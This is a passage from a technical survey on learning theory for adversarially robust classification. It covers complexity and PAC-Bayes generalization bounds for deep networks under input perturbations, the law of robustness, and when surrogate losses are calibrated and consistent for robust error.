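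Proofs based on covering have the same problem. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) cover the possible outputs of each layer with a finite list, assuming that the earlier layers have fixed that layer's inputs. Under attack, these inputs also depend on the later layers.

### Relaxed adversarial losses

The first analyses of networks avoided the problem by replacing the worst-case loss with a relaxed adversarial loss that contains no maximum over x′.

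Khim and Loh's tree transform moves the maximum over perturbations inside the network, so each neuron gets its own worst-case perturbation. This can only overestimate the damage, because a real adversary must choose one x′ for all neurons. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, point out that the overestimate grows exponentially with depth. For example, if every layer replaces a pair (a, b) with (a + b, a − b)/√2, two layers restore the original pair, so a 20-layer ReLU network can output the first coordinate of x = (3, 1) unchanged. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.0005 lowers this output by 0.0005. With separate perturbations, the changes add up instead of cancelling, and the estimated drop is 0.512, which is 1,024 times the actual drop.

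Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer under ℓ∞ attacks. Finding the worst loss of margin exactly is a hard quadratic problem over sign vectors. The relaxation optimizes over a larger set of matrices, which makes the optimum easy to compute but overestimates the loss. The penalty depends only on the weights and ε, so it is the same for every example, even one that no nearby perturbation harms.

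Gao and Wang (2021) instead used the loss at the input found by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest at x. The adversary may choose this input, so the loss there is at most the true adversarial loss, but it can be much smaller. For example, the network |x − 3| from the discussion of intercepts has a margin of 0.2 on a positive example at x = 3.2. With ε = 1, the true worst margin is 0, at x′ = 3, but FGSM steps past it to 2.2, where the margin is 0.8, which is larger than the margin without any attack.

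As Xiao and colleagues describe it, Gao and Wang's bound also assumes that the gradient of the loss never falls below some κ > 0, and κ appears in a denominator. The ρ-margin loss violates this assumption wherever the margin exceeds ρ, because the loss is flat there.

| Relaxed loss | Networks | Relation to the true adversarial loss | What a guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transform | any depth | at least as large | robust error on new data, if the relaxed training loss is small |
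| Semidefinite relaxation | one hidden layer | at least as large | robust error on new data, if the relaxed training loss is small |
| FGSM loss | any depth | at most as large | error under FGSM only |

For the first two losses, the training term in the bound is the relaxed loss, which can be large even when adversarial training has reduced the real adversarial loss to zero.

### Comparing two networks at one input

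Xiao and colleagues (first posted in 2022, journal version in 2026) bound the true adversarial loss. A covering proof has to show that two networks with similar weights have similar worst-case margins, even though the adversary may choose a different input for each. To show this, they compare both networks at a single input, which they call the intermediate adversarial example.

In one dimension, let f₁(x) = 0.1x and f₂(x) = −0.2x, and take a positive example at x = 2 with ε = 0.5. The worst input for f₁ is 1.5, with margin 0.15, and the worst input for f₂ is 2.5, with margin −0.5, so the worst-case margins differ by 0.65. The intermediate adversarial example is whichever of these inputs has the lower margin under its own function, here 2.5. The functions differ there by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, which is more than 0.65.

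The same inequality holds for any two functions, and Awasthi and colleagues had already used it in their covering proof for one hidden layer. It requires only that the intermediate adversarial example x̄ lie within the budget, which makes its size at most B + ε, so no formula for x̄ is needed.

A grid of about MB/t values of w approximates every function wx with |w| ≤ M to within t at an input of size B. If an attacker can change the input by up to ε, the grid needs about M(B + ε)/t values. With M = 1, B = 2, ε = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the grid grows from 20 values to 25.

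Xiao and colleagues state the comparison for arbitrary losses and combine it with an induction over layers.

### Covering the weights of every layer

The induction changes one weight matrix at a time while the input stays at x̄. If layer j changes by δⱼ in Frobenius norm, the output changes by at most

D·(B + ε)·δⱼ·(product of the other layers' limits), with D = max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/r)).

Here B is the largest ‖xᵢ‖ᵣ in the sample, and D is the dimension factor from the linear theorem with p = 2, which converts an ℓr bound on the attacked input into a bound on its ℓ2 norm. Summing the changes over all layers bounds the distance between two networks.

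The finite lists now contain weight matrices instead of layer outputs, so they do not depend on any input. A matrix with n entries and norm at most Mⱼ needs a list of at most (3Mⱼ/δⱼ)ⁿ matrices. Dudley's integral, a standard formula that combines covers at all scales, turns the sizes of these lists into a bound on the complexity:

AdvRad(F) ≤ (24/√m)·D·(B + ε)·√(N·log(3L))·∏Mⱼ,

where N = Σ hⱼhⱼ₋₁ is the number of weights. (The printed steps give 48 instead of 24. They also overestimate the diameter of the class by a factor of two, and correcting this brings the constant below 24.)

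If h is the largest of h₀, …, h_L, then N is at most Lh², and for r ≤ 2 the bound is of order

(B + ε)·h·√(L·log L)·∏Mⱼ/√m.

For r > 2, the bound has an additional factor of d^(1/2 − 1/r), which is √d for an ℓ∞ attack. Xiao and colleagues call h the width of the network, but h is a maximum that includes the input dimension, h₀ = d. The bound therefore depends on the dimension under every attack norm. For CIFAR-10, h is at least 3,072 even if every hidden layer is narrow.

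A second version of the theorem limits the ℓ1 norm of each row of each matrix. The bound then no longer depends on D, whatever the attack norm, as is the case for linear classifiers with p = 1, but the factor √N remains.

For L = 2, the bound of Xiao and colleagues is tighter than the 2020 covering bound only for extremely large samples, although they describe it as strictly tighter because it lacks a factor of √(log m). The two classes limit their weights differently, but when all k neurons are alike, the products of the limits are equal. The new bound is then about 32√(kd) times a common quantity, and the 2020 bound is about √(kd·log(36m)) times it. For m = 50,000, the 2020 factor is 3.8√(kd), about an eighth of the new one, and the new bound becomes smaller only when m exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰.

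They also call the bound comparable to ordinary complexity bounds in similar settings. Its dependence on h and L resembles the worst case of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, but that bound multiplies spectral norms instead of Frobenius norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm can be √h times as large in every layer, so for five layers of width 100, the product of Frobenius norms can be 100,000 times as large. The bound by Golowich and colleagues also uses Frobenius norms, but it has no width factor.

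### A lower bound without width or depth

Xiao and colleagues also prove that for some activation and some sample,

AdvRad(F) ≥ c·D·(B + ε)·∏Mⱼ/√m

for a constant c > 0. Their proof uses the identity as the activation. The network is then linear, and the lower bound for linear classifiers applies.

ReLU networks satisfy the same lower bound. Let every example have the same label and the same input x with ‖x‖ᵣ = B, and let each layer have a single non-zero neuron with the largest allowed weight. The network then outputs ±∏Mⱼ·(u·x)₊, where u is a vector of length 1 and the last layer can produce either sign. If the random signs average to a negative number, the best choice is a network that misclassifies every example, and the adversary can lower its margin to −D(B + ε)·∏Mⱼ. If they average to a positive number, setting the weights to zero gives at least 0. By Khintchine's inequality, c = 1/(2√2)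 works.

Any bound for this class must therefore include the product of norms, the budget and D, but it might not need √(N·log(3L)). For a network with 100,000 weights and L = 3, the upper bound is about 32,000 times the lower one. Ordinary complexity is within a factor of order √L of its lower bound, so either attacks make the complexity depend on width or most of the gap comes from a loose covering argument. The 2024 paper *Bridging the Gap* gives a covering bound that depends only logarithmically on width, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the covering argument.

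### Who was first

In the 2026 version, Xiao and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody before them had solved the problem of bounding adversarial Rademacher complexity (AdvRad) for deep networks, which came up in 2018. They do not cite Mustafa and colleagues, who presented their work at a conference in July 2022 and claimed the first bounds for deep networks that apply directly to the adversarial loss. Mustafa and colleagues do not state a bound on AdvRad, but they in effect bound it by covering the class of adversarial losses and applying Dudley's integral to the covers. Xiao and colleagues are therefore at best joint first, though their method and bound are different.

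Mustafa and colleagues handle the maximum over perturbations by covering the perturbation set with a fine grid. They treat each pair of a training example and a grid point as a separate, fixed input. If two networks have similar losses on all pairs, their worst-case losses are also similar. The number of grid points is exponential in d, but the complexity grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the grid increases it by a factor of about √d.

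For an ℓ∞ attack, their bound on the robust gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

L·√d·(B₂ + ε√d)·∏sⱼ·√(Σ Mⱼ²/sⱼ²) / (ρ√m),

where B₂ is the largest ‖xᵢ‖₂ and sⱼ limits the spectral norm of layer j. (For the last layer, sⱼ limits the largest row length instead.) Width enters only through logarithms and the ratios Mⱼ/sⱼ. The dimension appears twice, once because an ℓ∞ perturbation can have length ε√d, and once through the grid.

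The grid also works for attacks that do not add a small perturbation to the input. Four numbers describe a linear transformation of the image plane, such as a rotation or a shear, so the grid for these attacks is four-dimensional and d remains only inside logarithms. Mustafa and colleagues also prove that for smooth losses the gap shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m, up to logarithms, when the adversarial training loss is zero.

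### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound measures how much random noise the trained weights tolerate. If noise usually changes the network's outputs by less than ρ/4, the generalization gap is at most

4·√((KL + log(6m/δ))/(m − 1)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights lies from a distribution fixed before training. A network that tolerates more noise has a smaller KL and a smaller bound.

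Two groups extended this method to adversarial attacks, and Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate both results in one notation. The earlier one, by Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), bounds the error under particular gradient attacks. Changing the weights also changes the attack's direction, and controlling this again requires a gradient of at least κ. For a single-step ℓ2 attack, the bound contains the factor 1 + C with

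C = (ε/κ)·(s₁s₂⋯s_L)·(s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₁s₂⋯s_L).

C is 24,000 with four layers, spectral norms of 2, ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.01. The guarantee covers only the attack in question, for the same reason as with the FGSM loss.

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) removed this factor and bounded the true robust error. This is possible because, if noise changes the output by less than ρ/4 at every input of length up to B + ε, it changes the worst-case margin no more than it could change an ordinary margin, wherever the worst inputs lie. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound then holds with B + ε in place of B.

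The table below gives each bound on the gap, omitting constants, logarithms and the common factor 1/(ρ√m). Q is √(Σ Mⱼ²/sⱼ²). The PAC-Bayes bounds use the trained network's norms instead of the limits.

| Result | Attack covered | Size of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (2026) | worst case, any ℓr | D·(B + ε)·√N·∏Mⱼ |
| Mustafa and colleagues | worst case, ℓ∞ | (B₂ + ε√d)·L·√d·Q·∏sⱼ |
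| Farnia and colleagues (2018) | one gradient step, ℓ2 | (B + ε)·L·√h·(1 + C)·Q·∏sⱼ |
| Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) | worst case, ℓ2 | (B + ε)·L·√h·Q·∏sⱼ |

For an ℓ2 attack on a network with five 1,000 × 1,000 matrices whose Frobenius norms are ten times their spectral norms, the 2026 bound is about 60,000 times the 2023 PAC-Bayes bound, mainly because its product of norms is 100,000 times larger. If every matrix has rank one, the two norms are equal and the 2026 bound's dependence on depth is smaller by a factor of about L. Trained matrices rarely come close to rank one, so the PAC-Bayes bound will usually be tighter.

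These proofs usually add independent noise to every weight. Jin and colleagues allow correlated noise, so their bound depends on how strongly the weights correlate. They use the bound to derive a penalty on these correlations and report that the penalty improves adversarial training on several architectures.

### The bound for a small MNIST network

A network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs has L = 3 and N = 89,400 weights. For more than two classes, Xiao and colleagues bound the complexity of the adversarial ρ-margin losses by

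(48/(ρ√m))·D·(B + ε)·√(N·log(3L))·∏Mⱼ,

and the margin bound doubles this. The training set has 60,000 images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3, D is 28 and B + ε is 1.3. Assume Frobenius norms of 10, 10 and 3.2, which are typical of a common random initialisation, and ρ = 1. The bound on the robust gap is then about 2 million, which is uninformative.

Smaller weights would not make the bound informative, because they also shrink the margins. At an attacked image x′, the margin is at most √2·‖x′‖₂·∏Mⱼ, and D(B + ε) is at least ‖x′‖₂. A training image can therefore reach the margin ρ under attack only if D(B + ε)·∏Mⱼ/ρ is at least 1/√2, which makes the complexity term at least 123. If no image reaches ρ, the training loss and the complexity term still add up to at least 1, so the bound is uninformative for this architecture and sample size, whatever the weights.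 Reducing the complexity term from 123 to 0.1 would take about 90 billion images.

Results are no better for larger networks. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10⁹ on CIFAR-10 for VGG networks, a family of deep convolutional image classifiers. They call this the main limitation of their work.

### Weight norms and the robust gap in experiments

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training 88 models, comparing standard with adversarial training for VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used PGD attacks in the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, taking 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. For each network, they computed the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and divided it by the margin at the fifth percentile of the training set. The division matters because scaling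 up the weights increases both the norms and the margins.

The ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the errors were as follows.

| Training | Test inputs | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | unaltered | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| adversarial | unaltered | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| adversarial | attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

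Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference between the first and second rows to larger weight norms, and the difference between the second and third to factors in the bound that do not depend on training, including B + ε. The second explanation does not fit the numbers, because for pixel values up to 1, going from B to B + ε adds only 3%, while the gap more than doubles. The other new factor, h·√(log L), is in the thousands and may be largely an artefact of the proof.

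The first explanation is more plausible, but comparing two training methods cannot isolate the effect of the norms, because the methods also differ in many other ways. Xiao and colleagues therefore also varied weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, within adversarial training. Values from 0.001 to 0.009 reduced the norms, and the robust gap was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007. But training error rose as well, and at 0.009 the network failed completely, with 90% error on both training and test images. Part of the smaller gap therefore reflects a worse fit to the training data. The smallest norm product under adversarial training was 6.0 × 10¹², compared with 1.9 × 10¹² for standard training. Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that networks with small norms may be unable to fit attacked training images at all.

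Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of training images on CIFAR-100. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised the ordinary accuracy of a standard VGG-19 from 32% to 62%, but raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one only from 12% to 21%. Schmidt and colleagues likewise found that robust accuracy needed far more images than ordinary accuracy did. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their CIFAR-100 networks were too inaccurate to show much about norms.

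### Does the attack's share grow with the network?

A perturbation of size at most ε can change any loss by at most ε times the steepest slope of the losses, so the complexity under attack exceeds the ordinary complexity by at most that amount. For a fixed slope, this bound does not depend on the network's width or depth. Chu (2026) argues along these lines in *Concave Certificates* that it is counter-intuitive for the bounds of Awasthi, Xiao and their colleagues to grow with network size.

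Chu replaces the slope with a more precise measure, a growth function for each training example that gives the most the loss can rise when the input moves by at most t. The smallest concave curve above all these functions bounds the distributionally robust risk, which is the highest expected loss over all distributions within a given optimal-transport distance of the sample. This distance is the least average amount by which one must move the data to turn one distribution into the other. The curve can be much lower than a straight line with the steepest slope, and it exists even for some losses whose slope is unbounded. Chu also uses the growth functions to bound the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity without any factor for width, depth or the diameter of the inputs. Chu reports that in a classification experiment on real-world data, the difference did not grow sharply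 with the network's depth or width or with the dimension of the data.

Chu's generalization bound shrinks slowly with m because it replaces 1/√m with a transport budget of order m^(−1/d). For MNIST, with m = 60,000 and d = 784, this is 0.99, and halving it would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many images. The excess in the simple slope argument does not shrink with m at all. These results make it doubtful that the attack's share of the complexity must grow with the network, but they do not provide a usable sample complexity for images.

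*Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) applies the covering method to a more specialised architecture, whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative optimisation algorithm, here ADMM. Much as Xiao and colleagues do, the proof covers the parameters, uses Lipschitz constants to turn this into a cover of the outputs, and applies Dudley's integral. However, the complexity it bounds contains no maximum over perturbations, so the standard generalization theorem applies directly. As with the FGSM loss, the guarantee holds for the attack built into the definition, not for every perturbation within the budget.

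### The law of robustness

Norm bounds favour networks whose output changes slowly with the input, but such networks may be unable to fit the training set. A function has Lipschitz constant G if its output never changes by more than G times the distance between two inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a law of robustness which, as restated in *Does Order Matter*, says that fitting m noisy examples while keeping G bounded requires on the order of md parameters, for data distributions that satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. Fitting the examples with no limit on G requires far fewer. For MNIST, md is about 47 million, over 500 times the number of weights in the small network above.

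Bubeck and Sellke left open how this law relates to robust generalization. *Does Order Matter* connects the two for the squared loss with labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, which is the part of the squared error that no function of x can remove, and let R₀ be the average squared error on the unaltered training data. An ℓ2 attack can add at most Gε to each absolute error, so the adversarial training loss is at most (√R₀ + Gε)². The robust risk on new data is at least σ². The robust generalization gap is therefore at least

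σ² − (√R₀ + Gε)².

With σ² = 0.25, R₀ = 0.01, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. A smooth function that fits the noise in its training data must generalise badly under attack, because it fits attacked copies of that data almost as well.

A large gap requires a large complexity, and the complexity of functions with Lipschitz constant G is at most of order G/m^(1/d), so G must grow at least like m^(1/d). Earlier work found the same order for interpolation without an adversary. Restricting the analysis to functions with a small loss changes the order, which then depends on the budget.

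The lower bound on the gap depends little on the attack. In the example, setting ε to 0 raises the bound from 0.21 to 0.24, so it mainly measures overfitting to label noise. If the labels are nearly free of noise, as on MNIST, σ² and the bound are both close to zero. The growth rate is also weak in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, m^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the theorem hardly restricts G.

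## When minimising a surrogate loss also minimises robust error

The robust margin bound uses the ρ-margin loss, but adversarial training usually minimises a convex loss such as the logistic or hinge loss. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss can leave the robust error far above the best possible, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Whether this happens depends on the loss, the data distribution and the functions the learner may choose from.

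### Without an adversary, each input is a separate problem

Let φ be the surrogate loss, and let η be the probability that an example with input x has label +1. If the classifier's score f(x) at this input is α, the expected surrogate loss there, called the conditional risk, is

ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

The surrogate risk is the average of the conditional risk over all inputs. A learner free to use any function can choose the score at each input separately, so it minimises the surrogate risk by minimising the conditional risk at every input.

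For the hinge loss and η = 0.8, the conditional risk is 1 − 0.6α for scores α between −1 and 1, with a minimum of 0.4 at α = 1. Every score at or below zero has a conditional risk of at least 1. A learner whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum must therefore correctly give positive scores to almost all inputs with η = 0.8. For the logistic loss, the conditional risk is lowest at a score of log(η/(1 − η)), or about 1.39, which is also positive.

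The same argument works for any convex loss whose slope φ′(0) at zero is negative. The slope of the conditional risk at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above ½, this slope is negative, so the minimum lies at a positive score, and by convexity no negative score can have a conditional risk below φ(0). *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) restates the classical result that calibration and consistency are equivalent for continuous losses of the margin, and that a convex loss differentiable at zero has both properties exactly when φ′(0) < 0.

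### With an adversary, neighbouring inputs conflict

Suppose that half of the examples lie at x = 0, where 20% have label +1, and the other half at x = 1, where 80% do. The adversary can move each example by up to 0.6. Considered alone, each input allows a robust error of 0.2, which the classifier achieves by answering −1 everywhere within 0.6 of the first input, or +1 everywhere within 0.6 of the second. It cannot do both, because the two intervals overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest robust error it can achieve overall is 0.5, by giving the same answer throughout both intervals. If it gives the better answer throughout one interval but varies its answer within the other, the robust error is 0.6.

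The robust risk therefore does not split into a separate problem for each input. Meunier and colleagues show that the smallest conditional risk at a single input is the same with and without an adversary, because a function can be constant on the ball around that input. Calibration concerns one input at a time, so it does not account for conflicts between nearby inputs. It is still necessary for consistency but may no longer be sufficient.

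### Two identical classes on one ball

A small example shows how convex losses fail. In the version in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025), the two labels are equally likely and both classes are uniform on the ball of radius ε around the origin. The label is independent of the input, so no classifier has an error below ½, and a constant classifier achieves ½ even under attack.

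Let fₙ be 1/n everywhere except at the origin, where it is −1/n. From any point in the ball, the adversary can reach both the origin and other points, so it can lower the margin of every example to −1/n, whatever the label. Every fₙ therefore has robust error 1. Its worst-case surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. For a convex loss, no function has a lower risk than φ(0), because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0). The surrogate risk of the sequence therefore approaches its minimum, while the robust error stays at 1, twice its optimum.

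| Function | Worst-case hinge risk | Worst-case ρ-margin risk, ρ = 1 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 everywhere | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 0.01, but −0.01 at the origin | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |

The hinge risk is nearly the same for all three functions. The ρ-margin risk is clearly lowest for the first, which is one of the best robust classifiers.

The failure also occurs with linear classifiers, which have no isolated spots. For a classifier w·x on the same data, the worst-case hinge risk is 1 + ε‖w‖ᵣ*, so training shrinks the weights towards zero. But any non-zero weights, however small, have a robust error of 1, because the adversary can push every example in the ball across the boundary.

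### Why no convex loss works for every distribution

Meunier and colleagues generalise this example by showing that a surrogate loss φ can be calibrated under attack only if α = 0 does not minimise ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). If α = 0 does minimise this average, calibration fails at an input where both labels are equally likely. A sequence of functions can shrink to zero on the ball around that input while taking both signs there. The surrogate's conditional risk then approaches its minimum, but the adversary succeeds for both labels, so the conditional robust error is 1 instead of ½.

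Every convex loss violates the condition, by the same inequality as in the ball example, so no convex loss is calibrated under attack. Since consistency requires calibration, no convex loss is consistent for all distributions.

Some non-convex losses fail too. The sigmoid loss φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^α) satisfies φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1 for every α, so every score, including zero, minimises the average of φ(α) and φ(−α). Shifting the curve to the right by some τ > 0 fixes this, because the average is then largest at zero and falls towards ½ for large scores of either sign. Meunier and colleagues proved that such shifted losses are calibrated and conjectured that they are also consistent, but could prove only a weaker property.

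### Losses that keep scores away from zero

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, consider losses φ that are continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that tend to zero for large margins. They show that such a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if its minimal conditional risk at η = ½, where both classes are equally likely, is below φ(0).

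| Loss | Value at 0 | Minimal conditional risk at η = ½ | Consistent for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.69 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The ball example shows that the condition is necessary. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that it is also sufficient by using a minimax theorem, which partly restores the point-by-point analysis. The smallest robust error equals the smallest ordinary error on the worst data distribution that an adversary can produce by moving each example by at most ε. A similar theorem holds for the surrogate risk. Any sequence of functions that minimises the worst-case surrogate risk must also minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data.

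When the condition holds, any score in some fixed interval around zero has a surrogate loss at least a fixed amount above that of the best score, whatever the value of η. Near-optimal functions therefore rarely give such scores on the attacked data. The zero-one loss jumps at zero, so when scores stay away from zero, a perturbation that is nearly the worst for the surrogate is also nearly the worst for the zero-one loss, and the robust error approaches its minimum.

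There is also a direct proof that minimising the worst-case ρ-margin risk over all functions minimises robust error. The ρ-margin loss is never below the zero-one loss, and its smallest worst-case risk over all functions equals the smallest robust error. A function's excess robust error is therefore at most its excess worst-case ρ-margin risk.

The loss in the robust margin bound is therefore a sound target for a learner who can minimise it. But it is not convex, and it is constant on examples with a negative worst-case margin, so those examples contribute nothing to the gradient.

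### Calibration for linear models and small networks

In practice, learners choose from a limited class of functions, and a loss that works for all functions may fail for that class. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* for ℓ2 attacks on inputs of length at most 1. They define calibration and consistency relative to the best function in the class.

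A linear classifier w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1 is robust at an example only if the example's margin exceeds ε. Minimising a convex loss on the unperturbed margin does not guarantee this. When both labels are equally likely, the conditional risk of such a loss is smallest at w·x = 0, where the adversary succeeds for either label. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, used this to show that convex losses are not calibrated for these classifiers. The 2021 paper extends the result to functions g(w·x) + b with g continuous and non-decreasing, including a single ReLU unit with an intercept.

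Adversarial training uses the worst-case versions of convex losses. The paper also shows that these losses are not calibrated for any class that contains the zero function and can robustly assign either label to each input. Networks with one hidden layer satisfy both conditions when the inputs have norm greater than ε.

Meunier and colleagues object that both papers use a zero-one loss that counts a score of exactly 0 as wrong for both labels. When the labels are equally likely, the hinge loss is smallest at 0, so under this convention convex losses would be inconsistent even without an adversary.

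The result for networks, however, does not depend on the convention. Two ReLU neurons can compute the linear function w·x′, where w is a small nonzero vector perpendicular to the original input x. This function takes both signs within the perturbation budget, so its robust error at x is 1 under either convention. Its worst-case surrogate loss is φ(−ε‖w‖₂), which approaches φ(0) as w shrinks.

Bao and colleagues proposed losses, including the ρ-margin loss, for which φ(α) + φ(−α) never rises as α moves away from zero. The ρ-margin loss, applied to the unaltered margin of a unit-norm linear classifier, is calibrated in their sense exactly when ρ > ε. If ρ were smaller than ε, an example with a margin between ρ and ε would have zero loss even though the adversary could change its predicted label.

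Awasthi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the worst-case ρ-margin loss on networks with one hidden layer, provided that ΛW(1 − ε) ≥ ρ, where Λ bounds the output weights and W bounds the hidden weights.

These positive results use a modified definition called pseudo-calibration, which compares a function's conditional risk at an input with the lowest value that the class achieves at any input, rather than at that input. The two definitions can differ near the origin, for example, where no unit-norm linear classifier is robust and so none achieves the lowest value found elsewhere. The definitions agree for the networks when Λ is unlimited.

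### A disputed step from calibration to consistency

Bao and colleagues (2020) concluded that their calibrated losses are also consistent for linear classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) accept the calibration results, apart from differences in definition, but disprove this conclusion. For every continuous loss of the margin, there is a distribution on which the loss is inconsistent over unit-norm linear classifiers. The same is true of the worst-case versions of non-increasing losses, because the attack only replaces the margin t with t − ε, which gives another continuous loss. Citing private communication, Awasthi and colleagues report that a figure in Bao and colleagues' paper seemed to support the consistency claim because of an error in calculating the optimal robust error.

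The proof uses inputs on the unit disk whose labels follow a linear rule, with some labels flipped. The flips are more frequent in some places than in others, arranged so that the original rule remains the best robust classifier but a different one has lower surrogate risk. Calibration cannot prevent this because a linear classifier must use the same weight vector for all inputs.

Awasthi and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly over the unit circle and an attack budget of 0.71. Labels are always +1 on the right half of the circle and always −1 in the lower left quadrant. In the upper left quadrant, three quarters of the labels are −1. A unit-norm classifier w resists the attack only on inputs within 45 degrees of w or −w, which make up half of the circle. The best w points at 45 degrees, so that the labels are certain on both of these arcs, and its robust error is 50%. Minimising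 the hinge, logistic, ramp or sigmoid loss instead gives directions of 7 to 8 degrees, with a robust error of about 52.6% reported for the first three. The ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated in the 2020 sense, but they do no better than the convex ones.

The adversary is only part of the cause, because restricting the learner to unit-norm linear functions makes the hinge loss inconsistent on these data even without an adversary. Margins here never exceed 1, so the hinge loss is linear over the whole range, and minimising it maximises the average margin. The resulting direction is 8.1 degrees with or without an attack. On unperturbed data, this classifier has an error of 9.6%, while the best linear classifier has 6.3%.

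In a second simulation, some linear classifier has zero robust error. The positive examples lie on the vertical segment from (0.109, 0) up to the unit circle, the negative ones on its mirror image through the origin, and ε = 0.1. With w = (1, 0), every example has a margin of 0.109, just enough to resist the attack. The hinge and ramp losses tilt the classifier by 78 degrees, which raises the average margin to 0.51 but leaves some examples with margins below 0.1. (The paper prints robust errors of 7.0% for the hinge loss and 7.8% for the ramp loss, although the two classifiers are the same. A direct calculation gives 7.9%.)

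Two other losses reach a surrogate risk of zero on these data. One, which is convex and not calibrated, gives a robust error of 1.1%. The other, a ρ-margin loss with ρ slightly above ε, gives a robust error of zero. This matches the paper's theorem that a calibrated loss is consistent if the class contains a function with zero robust error and a function with the smallest surrogate risk that any function can have.

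### Which functions the learner may use

The abstract of the 2021 paper states that, without assumptions on the distribution, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the ρ-margin loss, which is continuous, is consistent for every distribution. The two results do not conflict because Frank and Niles-Weed minimise over all measurable functions, while the 2021 theorem restricts the minimisation to linear functions with ‖w‖₂ = 1.

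For the worst-case ρ-margin loss, the fixed norm causes the failure, not linearity. Suppose the class contains every positive multiple of each of its functions. Multiplying a function by a large constant moves every positive worst-case margin above ρ, where the loss is 0, and leaves the others at or below zero, where the loss is 1. The smallest surrogate risk and the smallest robust error in the class are then equal, so by the direct proof above the loss is consistent within the class for every distribution. This covers linear classifiers with unlimited weights and one-hidden-layer networks with unlimited output weights. For those networks, the 2021 paper assumes that one of them has zero robust error.

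The complexity term in the robust margin bound grows in proportion to W/ρ, so a learner with a small sample has to limit this ratio. The minimiser of the ρ-margin loss may then differ from the best robust classifier in the class. With more data, the learner can use a larger ratio, which reduces this problem.

Larger weights help convex losses only in special cases. In the example with two segments, w = (1, 0) has a worst-case margin of 0.009, so multiplying it by 112 brings the worst-case hinge loss to zero. Any linear classifier with nearly zero hinge risk then also has nearly zero robust error. But on the ball, larger weights only raise the hinge risk.

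### When the best robust classifier is unique

The ball is an unusual distribution, and a convex loss may work well on more typical data. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero robust error, for example because the two classes are more than 2ε apart, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent under attack. The result assumes that the learner may use any measurable function. When zero robust error is possible, no two examples with different labels can be perturbed to the same input, so neighbours no longer conflict.

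Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives a condition for overlapping classes. If the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal robust classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy. Two optimal robust classifiers are equivalent in this sense if, however the inputs on which they disagree are relabelled, the resulting classifier is still optimal. On the ball, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, but answering +1 at a single point and −1 elsewhere doubles the robust error, so the two are not equivalent.

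Two equally likely classes, normally distributed with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, show how the budget ε matters. With ε = 0.5, the only optimal classifier, up to degeneracy, switches from −1 to +1 at zero and has a robust error of 31%. With ε = 1.2, the adversary can shift both distributions to the centre, where they coincide, as in the attack on the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Both constant classifiers are then optimal, with a robust error of 50%. A function equal to −1/n left of zero and 1/n right of zero has a worst-case hinge risk of at most 1 + 1/n, against a minimum of 1, but its robust error stays at 58% as n grows. In general, for two equally likely normal classes with the same standard deviation, the optimal classifier is unique, up to degeneracy, exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means.

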